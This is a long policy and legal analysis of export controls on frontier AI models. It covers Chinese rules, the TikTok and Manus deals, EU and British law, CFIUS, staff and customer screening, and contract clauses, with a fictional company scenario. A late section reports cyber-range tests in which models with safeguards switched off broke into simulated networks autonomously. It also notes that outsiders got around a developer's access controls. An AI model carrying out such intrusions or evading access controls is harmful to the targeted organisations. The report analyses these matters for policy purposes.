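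A separate catalogue of technologies matters more for AI models. Technology in its "prohibited" category may not leave China, and technology in its "restricted" category needs an export license. In MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a notice of October 16, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue and invited public comment until November 15.

Chinese ministries have drafted rules that would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The restricted category could include models with at least two trillion parameters (the learned numbers in a model) or certain world-leading capabilities. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*,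 notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size, though the draft names no models.

The ministries would also prohibit exports of AI technology that generates malicious code and restrict exports of AI tools that help find software flaws. A Chinese counterpart to Mythos 5 would therefore probably need an export license.

### Foreign access to Chinese models

China has not publicly cut foreigners off from its leading models, but officials have considered it. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) describes meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about new export limits and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the talks also covered unreleased models.

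The October draft does not restrict most online access, because using a model through an app does not move restricted technology from China to another country. A MOFCOM spokesperson said the test is whether such a transfer takes place, as Xie and Huang (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* for the state news agency Xinhua.

| What a Chinese developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
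|---|---|
| Serves foreigners through a website, an app or an API | No license needed |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices | No license needed |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | License needed |
| Installs it on the developer's own cloud abroad | License needed, but can be automatic |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | License needed, but automatic |
| Shares weights that are already public | No license needed |

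This is close to BIS's approach in the AI Diffusion Rule and the opposite of Lutnick's letter, which treated use of the model as the danger. Under the draft, a foreign intelligence officer could still log in to a Chinese model for help with a cyberattack, unless the developer's safeguards stopped him. However, the spokesperson's assurance about online access mentioned only restricted models, so it is unclear whether a developer could offer foreigners a model based on prohibited technology.

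China and the United States also treat open-weight models differently. An American developer can normally publish its weights without asking BIS. Under the Chinese draft, the developer of a restricted model would need a license before publishing its weights.

The ministries began collecting information before the catalogue was final. Since October 16, exporters have had to register planned and ongoing transfers of the listed technologies and state the recipient, purpose and price. Six days later, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad (ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026)). The procedure has not stopped either company so far, but officials now learn about releases beforehand, while they can still prevent them.

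### TikTok's algorithm

TikTok belonged to ByteDance, a Chinese company whose top holding company is registered in the Cayman Islands. ByteDance's engineers developed the algorithm that chooses which videos each user sees. In 2020, while the first Trump administration was trying to force a sale of TikTok, China added this kind of technology to its list of restricted exports, so ByteDance needed Chinese permission to transfer the algorithm to a buyer.

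In 2024, Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business or face a ban. The law also forbids ByteDance and the new owners from cooperating to run the recommendation algorithm, according to Fortune (2026). China had insisted that the algorithm stay under Chinese control. It was hard to see how any sale could satisfy both governments unless the buyer replaced the algorithm that made TikTok worth buying.

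Both governments nevertheless approved a deal to spin off TikTok's US business in January 2026, as Semafor reported in *China, US sign off on TikTok US spinoff* (2026). A new American joint venture took over the security of US users' data and the algorithm that serves them. ByteDance kept just under 20 percent, and Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX took 15 percent each (Fortune, 2026). ByteDance stayed below 20 percent because the 2024 law treats an app as foreign-controlled once owners from an adversary country hold that much.

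ByteDance licensed TikTok's algorithm to the joint venture, which is retraining it on American users' data. ByteDance still owns the intellectual property and charges a fee for it, according to a memo by TikTok's chief executive cited by Trivium China (2026). Trivium China concludes that ByteDance gave up little apart from majority control of the venture.

The law lets the President decide whether a sale qualifies, and Trump had already approved this one, even though a license looks rather like the cooperation that Congress prohibited. The two governments' legal claims seemed incompatible but turned out to be negotiable once both wanted a deal. The Cayman registration made no difference to either government.

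### Meta and Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

Meta completed its purchase of Manus in late December for around $2 billion. It promised that there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus" and that the company would stop operating in China (OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026)). On January 8, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) announced that it and other departments would examine the deal. Officials called the two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing in March and then barred them from leaving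 China, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026).

On April 27, the foreign investment review office of China's main planning agency prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus. It ordered the companies to unwind the deal, which they had already closed (Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal*, 2026). Unwinding it was awkward because Manus employees had moved into Meta's Singapore offices, and Tencent and other investors had received their money (Capital Brief's *China blocks Meta's purchase of AI startup Manus*).

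The companies complied anyway. Lee (2026) reported in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* that Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus by June. In August, Manus told some users that it would delete the data they had generated since the sale. The founders had resumed control by September, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (2026), but it was still unclear who would own the company. Tencent, one of the investors that had sold to Meta, was reportedly in talks to become its largest shareholder.

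### Whether moving abroad ends a claim

The law firm Dechert describes the case, without naming the companies, in its *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). It believes the reviewers looked beyond the offshore registration to where the technology came from, how the intellectual property had left China and where the engineers had worked. If so, a company cannot escape Chinese review simply by moving its headquarters and dismissing its Chinese staff.

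Dechert's explanation fits the facts, but China never confirmed it. The published order was a one-line notice that gave no reasons, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026). China's practical power may also have mattered as much as its legal authority. The founders were in China and could not leave, and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. Nobody tested whether a court in Singapore would have enforced the order. A company whose founders, staff and investors had no remaining ties to China would have been much better placed to ignore it.

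Since then, China has made this kind of move harder to complete unnoticed. The October notice requires registration when a foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of listed technology in China, so selling the company can count as exporting its technology. An outbound investment regulation, in force since July, also applies export bans to technology that founders contribute to a foreign company in exchange for shares, as the law firm Zhong Lun explains in *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026* (2026).

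American law would produce a similar result. If Anthropic reincorporated in Ireland, the weights it had trained in Virginia would still be subject to the EAR. The move could even make its position worse, because the Irish company would be a foreign person and its American subsidiary might need a license to send it the weights.

A state's claim weakens over time if a company develops new technology entirely abroad, and it may end sooner if the company publishes its existing technology. Reincorporation alone changes the company's nationality but not where its technology originated.

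### What Britain and the EU could do

Britain's Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers control technology sent abroad by any means, including electronically. But they may restrict the public release of information or ordinary communication between scientists only as far as necessary. That limit would matter if they tried to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights.

The EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation applies in every member state, but national authorities issue the licenses. Its definition of an export includes making technology or software available electronically to people outside the EU. The wording is broader than BIS's and could cover letting a foreign customer download a model's weights. It is less clear whether it covers letting a customer only receive the model's answers.

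EU and British export controls focus on listed items, and officials wrote the lists mainly for specialized goods, software and know-how, not general-purpose models. But a national authority in the EU can tell an exporter that an unlisted item needs a license because it may be used for weapons of mass destruction, or for military purposes in a country under an arms embargo. Britain has a similar power. An EU country can also control unlisted items on its own for public security reasons, so France could restrict a new model without waiting for the rest of the EU.

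Britain and the EU generally have no equivalent of the deemed export. A Brazilian engineer in Paris can normally work with a French company's weights without an export license, because the weights have not left the EU. Unlike Lutnick's first letter, a European order based on these laws would therefore probably not lock a developer's foreign staff out of its offices.

Investment laws give governments more control over who owns a developer. Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021, buyers must get approval before acquiring more than 25 percent of a company in any of 17 sensitive fields, including AI. Ministers can block a deal, attach conditions or order the parties to reverse it. They can also review the purchase or licensing of an asset, such as an algorithm. The first deal they blocked, in 2022, would have let the University of Manchester license vision-sensing technology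 to a Beijing company.

In the EU, the European Commission can comment on a foreign investment, but national governments decide whether to allow it. France, for example, requires approval when a non-EU investor takes control of a company in a sensitive field, such as AI research, or acquires more than 25 percent of its voting rights. The threshold is 10 percent if the company is publicly listed.

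### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is based in London and develops Google's Gemini models with teams in California and elsewhere. Google bought the original British company in 2014. Britain's investment law doesn't cover deals completed before November 2020, so the government could not use it to undo that purchase. The government could review a future sale to another buyer.

Britain could also try to control what leaves London. If researchers there send model weights to California, that is an export from Britain, even within the same corporate group. If they train the model in an American data center, the finished weights may never be in Britain. Ministers would then have to control the researchers' code and know-how, which would be much harder to define and police.

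The American claim is stronger because the parent company is American, and so are any weights stored on its servers in the United States. DeepMind's British company, however, is a foreign person under the EAR. If Lutnick sent Google a letter about Gemini with the same wording as his Fable 5 letter, Google might have to stop its London researchers from using a model they helped build. Extending his later exemption for Anthropic's foreign employees to Google's might not solve this, because many of the researchers work for a British subsidiary rather than for Google itself.

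If the British and American governments both imposed restrictions at once, Google could be barred from sending its London team's work to California and from sharing its California team's model with London. Under present law, neither government would need the other's consent. Nothing like this has happened, and Britain would have good reasons to avoid it, since most of the computing power and money come from the American side.

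### Mistral

Mistral is a French company based in Paris. Its shareholders include Nvidia and several American venture capital firms, and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML bought about 11 percent of it in September 2025. None of these minority stakes makes Mistral American under the export rules. France could probably block an American takeover, and it has authority over any weights stored in Paris.

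The United States still has some leverage over Mistral. The company trains its models on Nvidia chips, and BIS could make it harder to buy more. BIS also claims authority over every item inside the United States, whatever its origin. Mistral has offered models through Microsoft's cloud service. If a closed Mistral model is on a Microsoft server in Virginia, that copy is subject to the EAR, and sending it back to Paris would be an export. The copy already in Paris would not be subject to the EAR, so Mistral could keep serving French customers from there.

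Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models. No government can withdraw those weights from companies that have already downloaded them, so these models are the safest choice for a customer worried about competing claims. A customer that uses Mistral's closed models depends on the French government instead of the US government. It may prefer this, but France could also restrict exports in a crisis.

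### Laws against obeying foreign orders

A government can also forbid companies on its territory to follow another country's orders. European governments did this in 1982. The Reagan administration had tried to stop a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe by banning foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and foreign companies using American technology under license, from supplying equipment. Britain ordered several companies to ignore the ban under its Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980. France ordered Dresser France, an American-owned subsidiary, to deliver its compressors. A Dutch court told another American-owned subsidiary to honor its contract, reasoning that a company registered in the Netherlands was Dutch.

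Washington retaliated by cutting Dresser France off from American goods and technology, but dropped the pipeline restrictions in November. The compressors were already in France, so French officials could make sure that a ship left port with them. They could not have switched a hosted model like Fable 5 back on.

The EU's Blocking Statute of 1996 prohibits European companies from complying with the foreign laws listed in its annex, all of which are American measures concerning Cuba or Iran. Neither ECRA nor the EAR is on the list, so the statute does not stop a European company from obeying an American export order about an AI model.

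The European Commission could add ECRA to the annex unless the European Parliament or the member states objected. It has political reasons not to. EU governments run their own export controls and often coordinate them with Washington, so listing ECRA would outlaw compliance with a system they partly rely on. Listing it would make more sense if the United States used the law to pressure Europe over something unrelated to security.

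Even then, the statute would do little for a European customer. It binds people living in the EU and companies incorporated there, not Anthropic's American parent company. The operator of the Frankfurt data center might have to ignore an American order, but it could hardly run the model if Anthropic deleted the weights or withdrew the keys. European companies subject to both laws would face penalties whichever they obeyed, unless the Commission exempted them.

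The statute is also hard to enforce, because a careful company can often find a reason other than American law to end a contract. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered a German telephone company that had canceled an Iranian bank's contracts. The court held that a company may end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying a listed American law, it has to prove that it had another reason.

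### China's blocking orders

Under China's blocking rules, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) can forbid compliance with a particular foreign measure without relying on a fixed list of foreign laws. It did so for the first time on May 2, 2026, when it ordered companies to disregard American sanctions on five Chinese oil refineries. According to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026), the order also binds foreign nationals in China and the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies.

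A company that disobeys can receive a warning, an order to change its conduct or a fine, though the rules do not set an amount (Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026)). A harsher regulation, issued in April 2026, lets officials put foreign organizations on a "malicious entity list" if they help another state exercise what China considers improper jurisdiction. Listed organizations can lose their Chinese assets and be barred from dealing with Chinese companies. Chinese citizens and organizations harmed by such measures can also sue.

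The May order was about oil sanctions, but MOFCOM could use the same power against restrictions on AI. Suppose an American license lets a German carmaker use a frontier model on condition that its Shanghai subsidiary has no access. If MOFCOM prohibited compliance with that condition, the subsidiary could break Chinese law by helping to enforce it, and the carmaker could lose its license if the condition was not enforced. In *China Issues Its First Blocking Order* (2026), the law firm Squire Patton Boggs advises companies caught in the refinery dispute to ask MOFCOM for an exemption or the US Treasury for a license, but either government could refuse.

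The refinery dispute may end the way the pipeline dispute did. Morrison Foerster cites media reports that Trump, after visiting China in May, was considering lifting the sanctions on all five refineries.

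## What must a company with foreign owners, staff and customers prepare for?

Kestrel, the fictional port software company, has Chinese shareholders, a Singaporean parent and a subsidiary in Texas. Another American order like the one in June could affect all of them. Preparing for such an order also carries legal risks. For example, an employer can break civil rights law by screening its staff more strictly than an export order requires.

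### Foreign investors

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments in American businesses for security risks. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) explains that CFIUS has authority over deals that give a foreigner direct or indirect control. If the Beijing company bought out Kestrel's Shenzhen shareholder, it would indirectly take control of Kestrel US. CFIUS could therefore review the sale, even though the buyer and seller are both Chinese companies and the shares are in a Singaporean one.

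CFIUS can also review some minority stakes in companies that work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive data. The size of the stake matters less than the rights that come with it. According to the Compute Law Blog, a stake is reviewable if the investor gets unpublished technical information, a board seat or observer role, or a say, beyond voting its shares, in decisions about the technology.

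Most filings are voluntary, but eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* requires an investor that is at least 49 percent owned by a foreign government to file if it acquires 25 percent or more of the votes in such a company. Few sovereign wealth funds could afford that much of a leading AI developer. The other mandatory filing matters more here because it depends on export controls. Under the US Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), investors in a company that makes critical technology must generally file if exporting that technology to them would require US authorization.

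Suppose Kestrel Singapore wants to buy 5 percent of an American AI developer and send an observer to its board. CFIUS would check whether the developer would need a license to export its technology to Singapore, Kestrel's principal place of business, or to the country of anyone who holds at least 25 percent of Kestrel's votes. The Beijing and Shenzhen companies hold 30 and 25 percent, so a license requirement for China alone would make a CFIUS filing mandatory. Kestrel would have to file at least 30 days before closing or risk a penalty of $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

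### Whether an export order makes a model a critical technology

*31 C.F.R. § 800.215* (2020) includes emerging technologies controlled under section 4817 of ECRA in CFIUS's definition of critical technologies. Lutnick cited section 4817 in his June 12 letter. If the letter was valid, it probably made Fable 5 and Mythos 5 critical technologies. Because the letter required a license for every destination, a French insurer that wanted an observer on Anthropic's board would then have had to file with CFIUS. The license requirement lasted until June 30, when Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required", as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

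There are two reasons to doubt that the letter had this effect. First, the government apparently skipped the process for identifying emerging technologies, so the models may never have been properly controlled under section 4817. Second, under the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, officials may use section 4817 only for technologies that are not already critical on other grounds. One such ground is a BIS listing for reasons of regional stability, and BIS had listed the weights of large closed models for that reason in entry 4E091. If Fable 5's weights met that entry's conditions, they were already a critical technology and section 4817 did not apply to them. The government could reply that the letter controlled the whole model and not just its weights.

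A developer that gave foreign investors board or information rights while entry 4E091 was in the regulations should also check whether those investments required a CFIUS filing. The entry stayed in the regulations until November 2026, and the Treasury, which runs CFIUS, was not obviously bound by the Commerce Department's promise not to enforce it. Now that BIS has deleted the entry, having a large closed model does not by itself make a developer a critical technology company, although another order under section 4817 could.

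BIS has normally controlled emerging technologies through public rules, and the *“Emerging and Foundational Technologies” Update* from the law firm Linklaters describes how those rules affect CFIUS filings. But is-informed letters are private, so an investor may have no way of knowing that a developer has received one. A careful investor would ask the developer to promise, before the deal closes, that it has received no such letter and will report any that arrives.

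Kirkland & Ellis (2026) advise companies to settle the critical-technology question early in a deal. Latham & Watkins' *6 Key Takeaways From the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* gives figures that support this advice. In 2025, 51 of the 140 short filings were mandatory, and CFIUS twice formally found that parties had not complied with the filing requirement. It also asked for a full notice after 36 of the short filings, up from 17 the year before. CFIUS assesses a short filing in 30 days, but a full notice can take 90 or more. The Treasury hopes to speed this up for frequent investors by vetting them in advance, starting in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*).

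A developer can avoid most of these questions by selling shares that carry no special rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners. CFIUS would usually have no authority over a foreign partner that held only those shares, but it might if the partner also had a contract giving it unpublished technical details of the models.

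### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's offering documents give the June order as an example of how government action could hurt its business. The company warned that such measures could cause "significant reputational harm" however they turn out (*Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report in Business Standard). It also warned that its views on AI safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

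According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic told investors that people of some nationalities may need authorization to see its technology or source code, even inside the United States. It said that restrictions like those in June could return, last longer or cover more models. It also disclosed that its compliance measures had not always worked, that outsiders had got around its controls, and that it had voluntarily reported some violations to the authorities.

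Companies have reason to list every conceivable risk in these documents because investors can sue over one that was left out, so the warnings reveal little about how likely another order is. The admission about past violations is more informative because it describes something that happened. Zhou's summary does not identify the violations or indicate whether they involved model access.

Kestrel would have to be equally careful if it sold shares in the United States after losing a model. In a 2021 case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened.

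A Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, also restricts giving certain data about Americans to parties with ties to China. It covers any foreign company that is at least half owned by Chinese companies, taken together. That includes Kestrel's parent in Singapore, so Kestrel US already cannot freely give its parent large sets of Americans' health or location data, even to train a model.

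### Screening employees

American employers have to follow export orders without discriminating unlawfully. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers to reject applicants or fire workers because of their citizenship status. It protects US citizens, most permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, but allows discrimination that another law requires. BIS uses the same statute to define a foreign person, so employers that apply its definition exactly should find little conflict between the two sets of rules. Under an order like June's, Kestrel US could take the model away from a French engineer on a work visa, but would have no legal reason to take it from her colleague with a green card.

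An employer who relied on the first news reports could easily have misjudged which staff the order covered. Fortune (2026) reported that it covered Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, and the exemption for permanent residents became clear only when Bloomberg published the letter four days later.

An employer that is too cautious about export rules can face discrimination claims. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department concluded that its export checks discriminated against immigrants. Among other things, the company had required permanent residents to show a foreign passport before they could start work. The department's guidance that year told employers to keep export checks separate from the form on which every new employee proves their right to work.

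The immigration statute covers hiring and firing, so removing an existing employee's access to a tool is less risky than rejecting an applicant. But Title VII of the Civil Rights Act also forbids national origin discrimination in working conditions. An employer should not ask where people were born, and BIS's rules do not depend on birthplace.

The penalties still encourage employers to be too strict. A first violation of the rules against citizenship discrimination costs at most a few thousand dollars per person, plus any back pay, while a single export violation can cost hundreds of thousands. A Kestrel manager who thinks only about fines will therefore deny the green-card holder access.

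### Checking customers' nationality

HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy after the June order to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality, and presumes that it did so to comply with the order. The policy only describes what Anthropic may collect, so the change does not show that the company has started checking anyone's citizenship or nationality.

Checking everyone would be difficult even with a good system. Suppose a provider has 10 million users in the United States, 5 percent of them are foreign persons, and its check is right 99 percent of the time. The check would let in 5,000 foreign persons and lock out 95,000 people entitled to access. Under the June letter, giving access to each of those 5,000 could have been a violation.

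Restricting customers more than the law requires is also risky. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act bars businesses from refusing customers because of their citizenship or immigration status, except where federal law requires it. The exception would protect a San Francisco developer that blocked foreigners to obey an export order, but only until the order ended.

In Europe, a provider needs a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to ask for someone's nationality. The GDPR allows companies to process data to meet a legal obligation, but the obligation must come from EU or member-state law, so an American export order does not count. The provider would probably claim a "legitimate interest" instead, and would have to show that it needs the data and that its interest outweighs the customer's privacy.

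In June, a provider would have struggled to show that it needed to ask customers in Paris for their nationality. Nearly all of them were foreign persons, so their answers would mostly have confirmed what the provider could assume. Even an American there might have been excluded, because Lutnick's order covered every destination. The provider would have a better argument if an order covered only citizens of certain countries, because nationality would then determine whether most European customers could keep their accounts.

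The GDPR also requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, so recording a yes or no is safer than keeping a copy of a passport. If the provider uses software to match the passport photo to the customer's face, it is processing biometric data, which is subject to much stricter rules. Fines for serious violations can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher.

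### Sales through cloud platforms

Many customers never deal with the model's developer. Kestrel might get a model from a cloud company and build it into software for the port of Rotterdam, which gives accounts to its planners. The developer knows the cloud company, the cloud company knows Kestrel, and only the port knows who the planners are.

Even if only the developer receives an is-informed letter, others in the chain can still be liable, because the EAR also forbid anyone to knowingly help with a violation. If a cloud company heard that the developer had lost permission to serve foreigners, it could not keep supplying them from its own copy of the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* therefore advises customers to check whether any suppliers are still sending requests to a suspended model.

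Kestrel could also receive its own letter. Mayer Brown warns that if BIS sticks to the reasoning in the June letter, it could apply that reasoning to any company with AI-based cloud products, especially tools that find software flaws. Kestrel's ship-scheduling service is an unlikely target, but a product that scanned port computers for weaknesses would be a more plausible one.

Each company knows only its own customers, so it makes sense for each to vouch for them. The port could confirm to Kestrel which of its planners qualify, and Kestrel could pass on the confirmation without collecting passports. BIS has not promised to accept such confirmations for hosted models, so a developer might still refuse to rely on them.

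### Contracts

A supplier that stops serving a customer because of a government order often has a defense even if the contract does not mention such orders. For sales of goods, the American Uniform Commercial Code excuses a seller who obeys an order in good faith, "whether or not it later proves to be invalid". Courts apply a similar principle to services. A customer who thinks the June letter was unlawful would therefore have a poor case against Anthropic for obeying it.

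An American customer has a somewhat better argument, because the letter did not forbid Anthropic from serving Americans. Anthropic would answer that it could not tell Americans from foreigners in time. That answer was convincing in June, but it will be less convincing if a developer has had a year to build a system to do this and has not built one.

Many contracts also have a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when something outside its control stops it from performing. Kestrel could not safely rely on one against the port of Rotterdam. If it can run its software on an older model, the order has made its work harder or worse but not impossible, and American courts rarely excuse a party for that reason. Some courts also consider whether the event was foreseeable, and Anthropic has already warned investors that the restrictions could return.

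**Suspension clauses** have the most influence on how far a shutdown goes. A customer can ask for a clause that commits the developer to suspend only what an order covers, share the order's exact wording if the law allows it, and restore service as soon as the order ends. Having the wording would have helped customers in the four days before the June letter became public.

**Refunds** depend on how the customer pays. A customer who pays per request stops paying when the service stops, but a company that has reserved capacity for a year may still have to pay for it. That company should ask for a credit for each day without service and a right to cancel if an outage lasts more than a set number of days. Fable 5 was offline for about 18 days, so a customer could have cancelled under a seven-day limit but not a 30-day one.

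**Substitute models** are harder to specify, because a contract can promise an older model but not an equally good one. Greenberg Traurig advises customers to check their own promises before switching, including any about how they handle data and test new software. A model from a second American developer helps only if an order targets the first developer alone. An open-weight model on the customer's own servers is the only substitute that no provider can switch off.

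### Penalties

Under ECRA, a willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The government can also impose a civil penalty without proving intent. The maximum civil penalty per violation is twice the value of the transaction or an inflation-adjusted amount ($374,474 as of January 2025), whichever is greater. BIS can also ban a company from exporting, which would be worse than a fine for most software businesses.

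The provider in the earlier example could in theory owe about $1.9 billion if BIS counted each of the 5,000 foreign persons as one violation. BIS has never published how it would count violations involving a hosted model. Penalties are usually far below the maximum but can still be large. In 2025 the chip-design company Cadence pleaded guilty and agreed to pay more than $140 million for illegal sales linked to a Chinese military university. BIS treats a company more leniently if it reports its own violations, which helps explain why Anthropic did.

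### Which precautions would have helped in June?

Most published advice comes from law firms, which also sell the reviews they recommend. The advice may still be good, but the June shutdown is its only real test so far.

| Precaution | Who recommends it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a second model ready | Greenberg Traurig | Good: Anthropic's other models stayed online throughout |
| Find every product that uses the model | Greenberg Traurig | Plausible, since a company cannot redirect requests it does not know about, but nobody has measured the benefit |
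| Map which staff are foreign nationals | Greenberg Traurig | Weak: Anthropic cut off everyone at first, and the June 26 exemption covered listed companies' foreign staff |
| Review supplier contracts | HSF Kramer | Untested: Legion sued the government, not Anthropic |
| Negotiate with the government instead of suing | HSF Kramer | One success, by a developer that had a flaw to fix and could fix it |
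| Keep export checks separate from hiring forms | Justice Department | Good: General Motors paid for mixing them |

HSF Kramer's advice on negotiating is of little use to customers, because a company like Kestrel has nothing comparable to Anthropic's new classifier to offer the government.

### Kestrel's first 24 hours

Anthropic's ownership policy bars Kestrel, so suppose Kestrel uses a new hosted model from another American developer. Its main product, which assigns ships to docks in Houston and Rotterdam, runs on this model. Its engineers in Austin and Singapore also use the model to write code, while its customer help desk runs on an older model. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on a Friday in June, the developer receives a letter worded like Lutnick's first letter.

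**The first five hours.** It is already 5:21 on Saturday morning in Singapore, and Kestrel's managers are asleep. The letter takes effect at once, but nobody has told Kestrel about it. If the developer acts as quickly as Anthropic did, the model goes offline at about 10 p.m. Eastern Time, which is 4 a.m. in Rotterdam. The scheduling software stops in both ports, and the night shift in Rotterdam has to assign docks by hand. The engineers lose their coding tool, but the help desk keeps working.

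**In hours five to twelve,** engineers in Austin switch the scheduling software to the developer's older model. They first have to find every place where the software requests the new one, including settings that automatically pick the latest version. They should test the older model on the previous day's arrivals before it assigns real ships. If they use a different company's model and it will process personal data from Rotterdam, the GDPR requires the port's authorization for the new supplier.

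Kestrel should not assume it has permission to use the new model just because the cloud company's copy still answers requests from Singapore. Once Kestrel's managers know about the order, using that copy could mean helping with a violation. They should record when they stopped using the new model and what replaced it, and notify customers by the deadline in their contracts.

**Hours twelve to twenty-four.** On Saturday morning in Austin, the developer offers to restore the new model for customers that can confirm which of their users are not foreign persons. Anthropic did not manage this in June. Kestrel must now work out which of its users are foreign persons.

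| User | Access to the new model |
|---|---|
| American engineer in Austin | Restored |
| Indian engineer in Austin with a green card | Restored |
| French engineer in Austin on a work visa | Blocked |
| Singaporean engineer in Singapore | Blocked |
| American engineer working for the parent in Singapore | Probably blocked, because the employer is foreign and the access is from abroad |
| Planner at the port of Houston | Restored, unless the planner is a foreign person |
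| Planner at the port of Rotterdam | Blocked |

Kestrel US may ask everyone in Austin who uses the model whether they are a US citizen, a permanent resident, a refugee or a person granted asylum. A single yes or no is enough, because the order treats all foreign persons alike. The company should ask every user there, not only those with foreign names or accents, and keep the answers out of their hiring files. It can ask the port of Houston to confirm which planners qualify. It has no good reason to ask the Rotterdam planners, since their access stays blocked whatever they answer.

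By Saturday evening, the ports' scheduling software is running again on the older model, and some of the Austin engineers can use the new one. Their colleagues in Singapore will be tempted to borrow an Austin login. Kestrel should block that before Monday, because sharing a login could be an export violation.

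## Do access restrictions work, and how do dependent countries respond?

An order like the one that stopped Kestrel's software disrupts many companies that have done nothing wrong, so it should bring a benefit that justifies the disruption. The government might want to keep dangerous abilities away from adversaries, slow the copying of American models or gain time to fix a flaw. The evidence suggests that a restriction can gain a few months at most, and that the government used the time from the June order poorly.

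### What an attacker could gain

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company. By December, two OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security and no way in planted by its designers (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

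*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. Its fastest attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the family that officials had asked OpenAI to hold back in June, failed every time.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. So the test doesn't show that a subscriber could break into a real company. But safeguards sometimes fail, and an attack that costs less than a night in a hotel gives governments good reason to care who can use such a model.

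### Keeping abilities from adversaries

Restricting access to a model keeps its capabilities from an adversary only until the adversary can get them elsewhere. The most likely alternative is a Chinese open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw once people have downloaded it. Several groups have measured how far these models trail the best closed ones.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. The gap for leading open-weight models was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from short tests of particular skills, and the 7-month figure comes from multi-step simulated attacks. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, found that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old American model on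 cyber tasks and a six-month-old one overall. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated an average lag of four months across all abilities in the first part of 2026.

Other estimates of the lag are longer. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's model about 8 months behind. The blog post *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, so the private-test figure may be more accurate.

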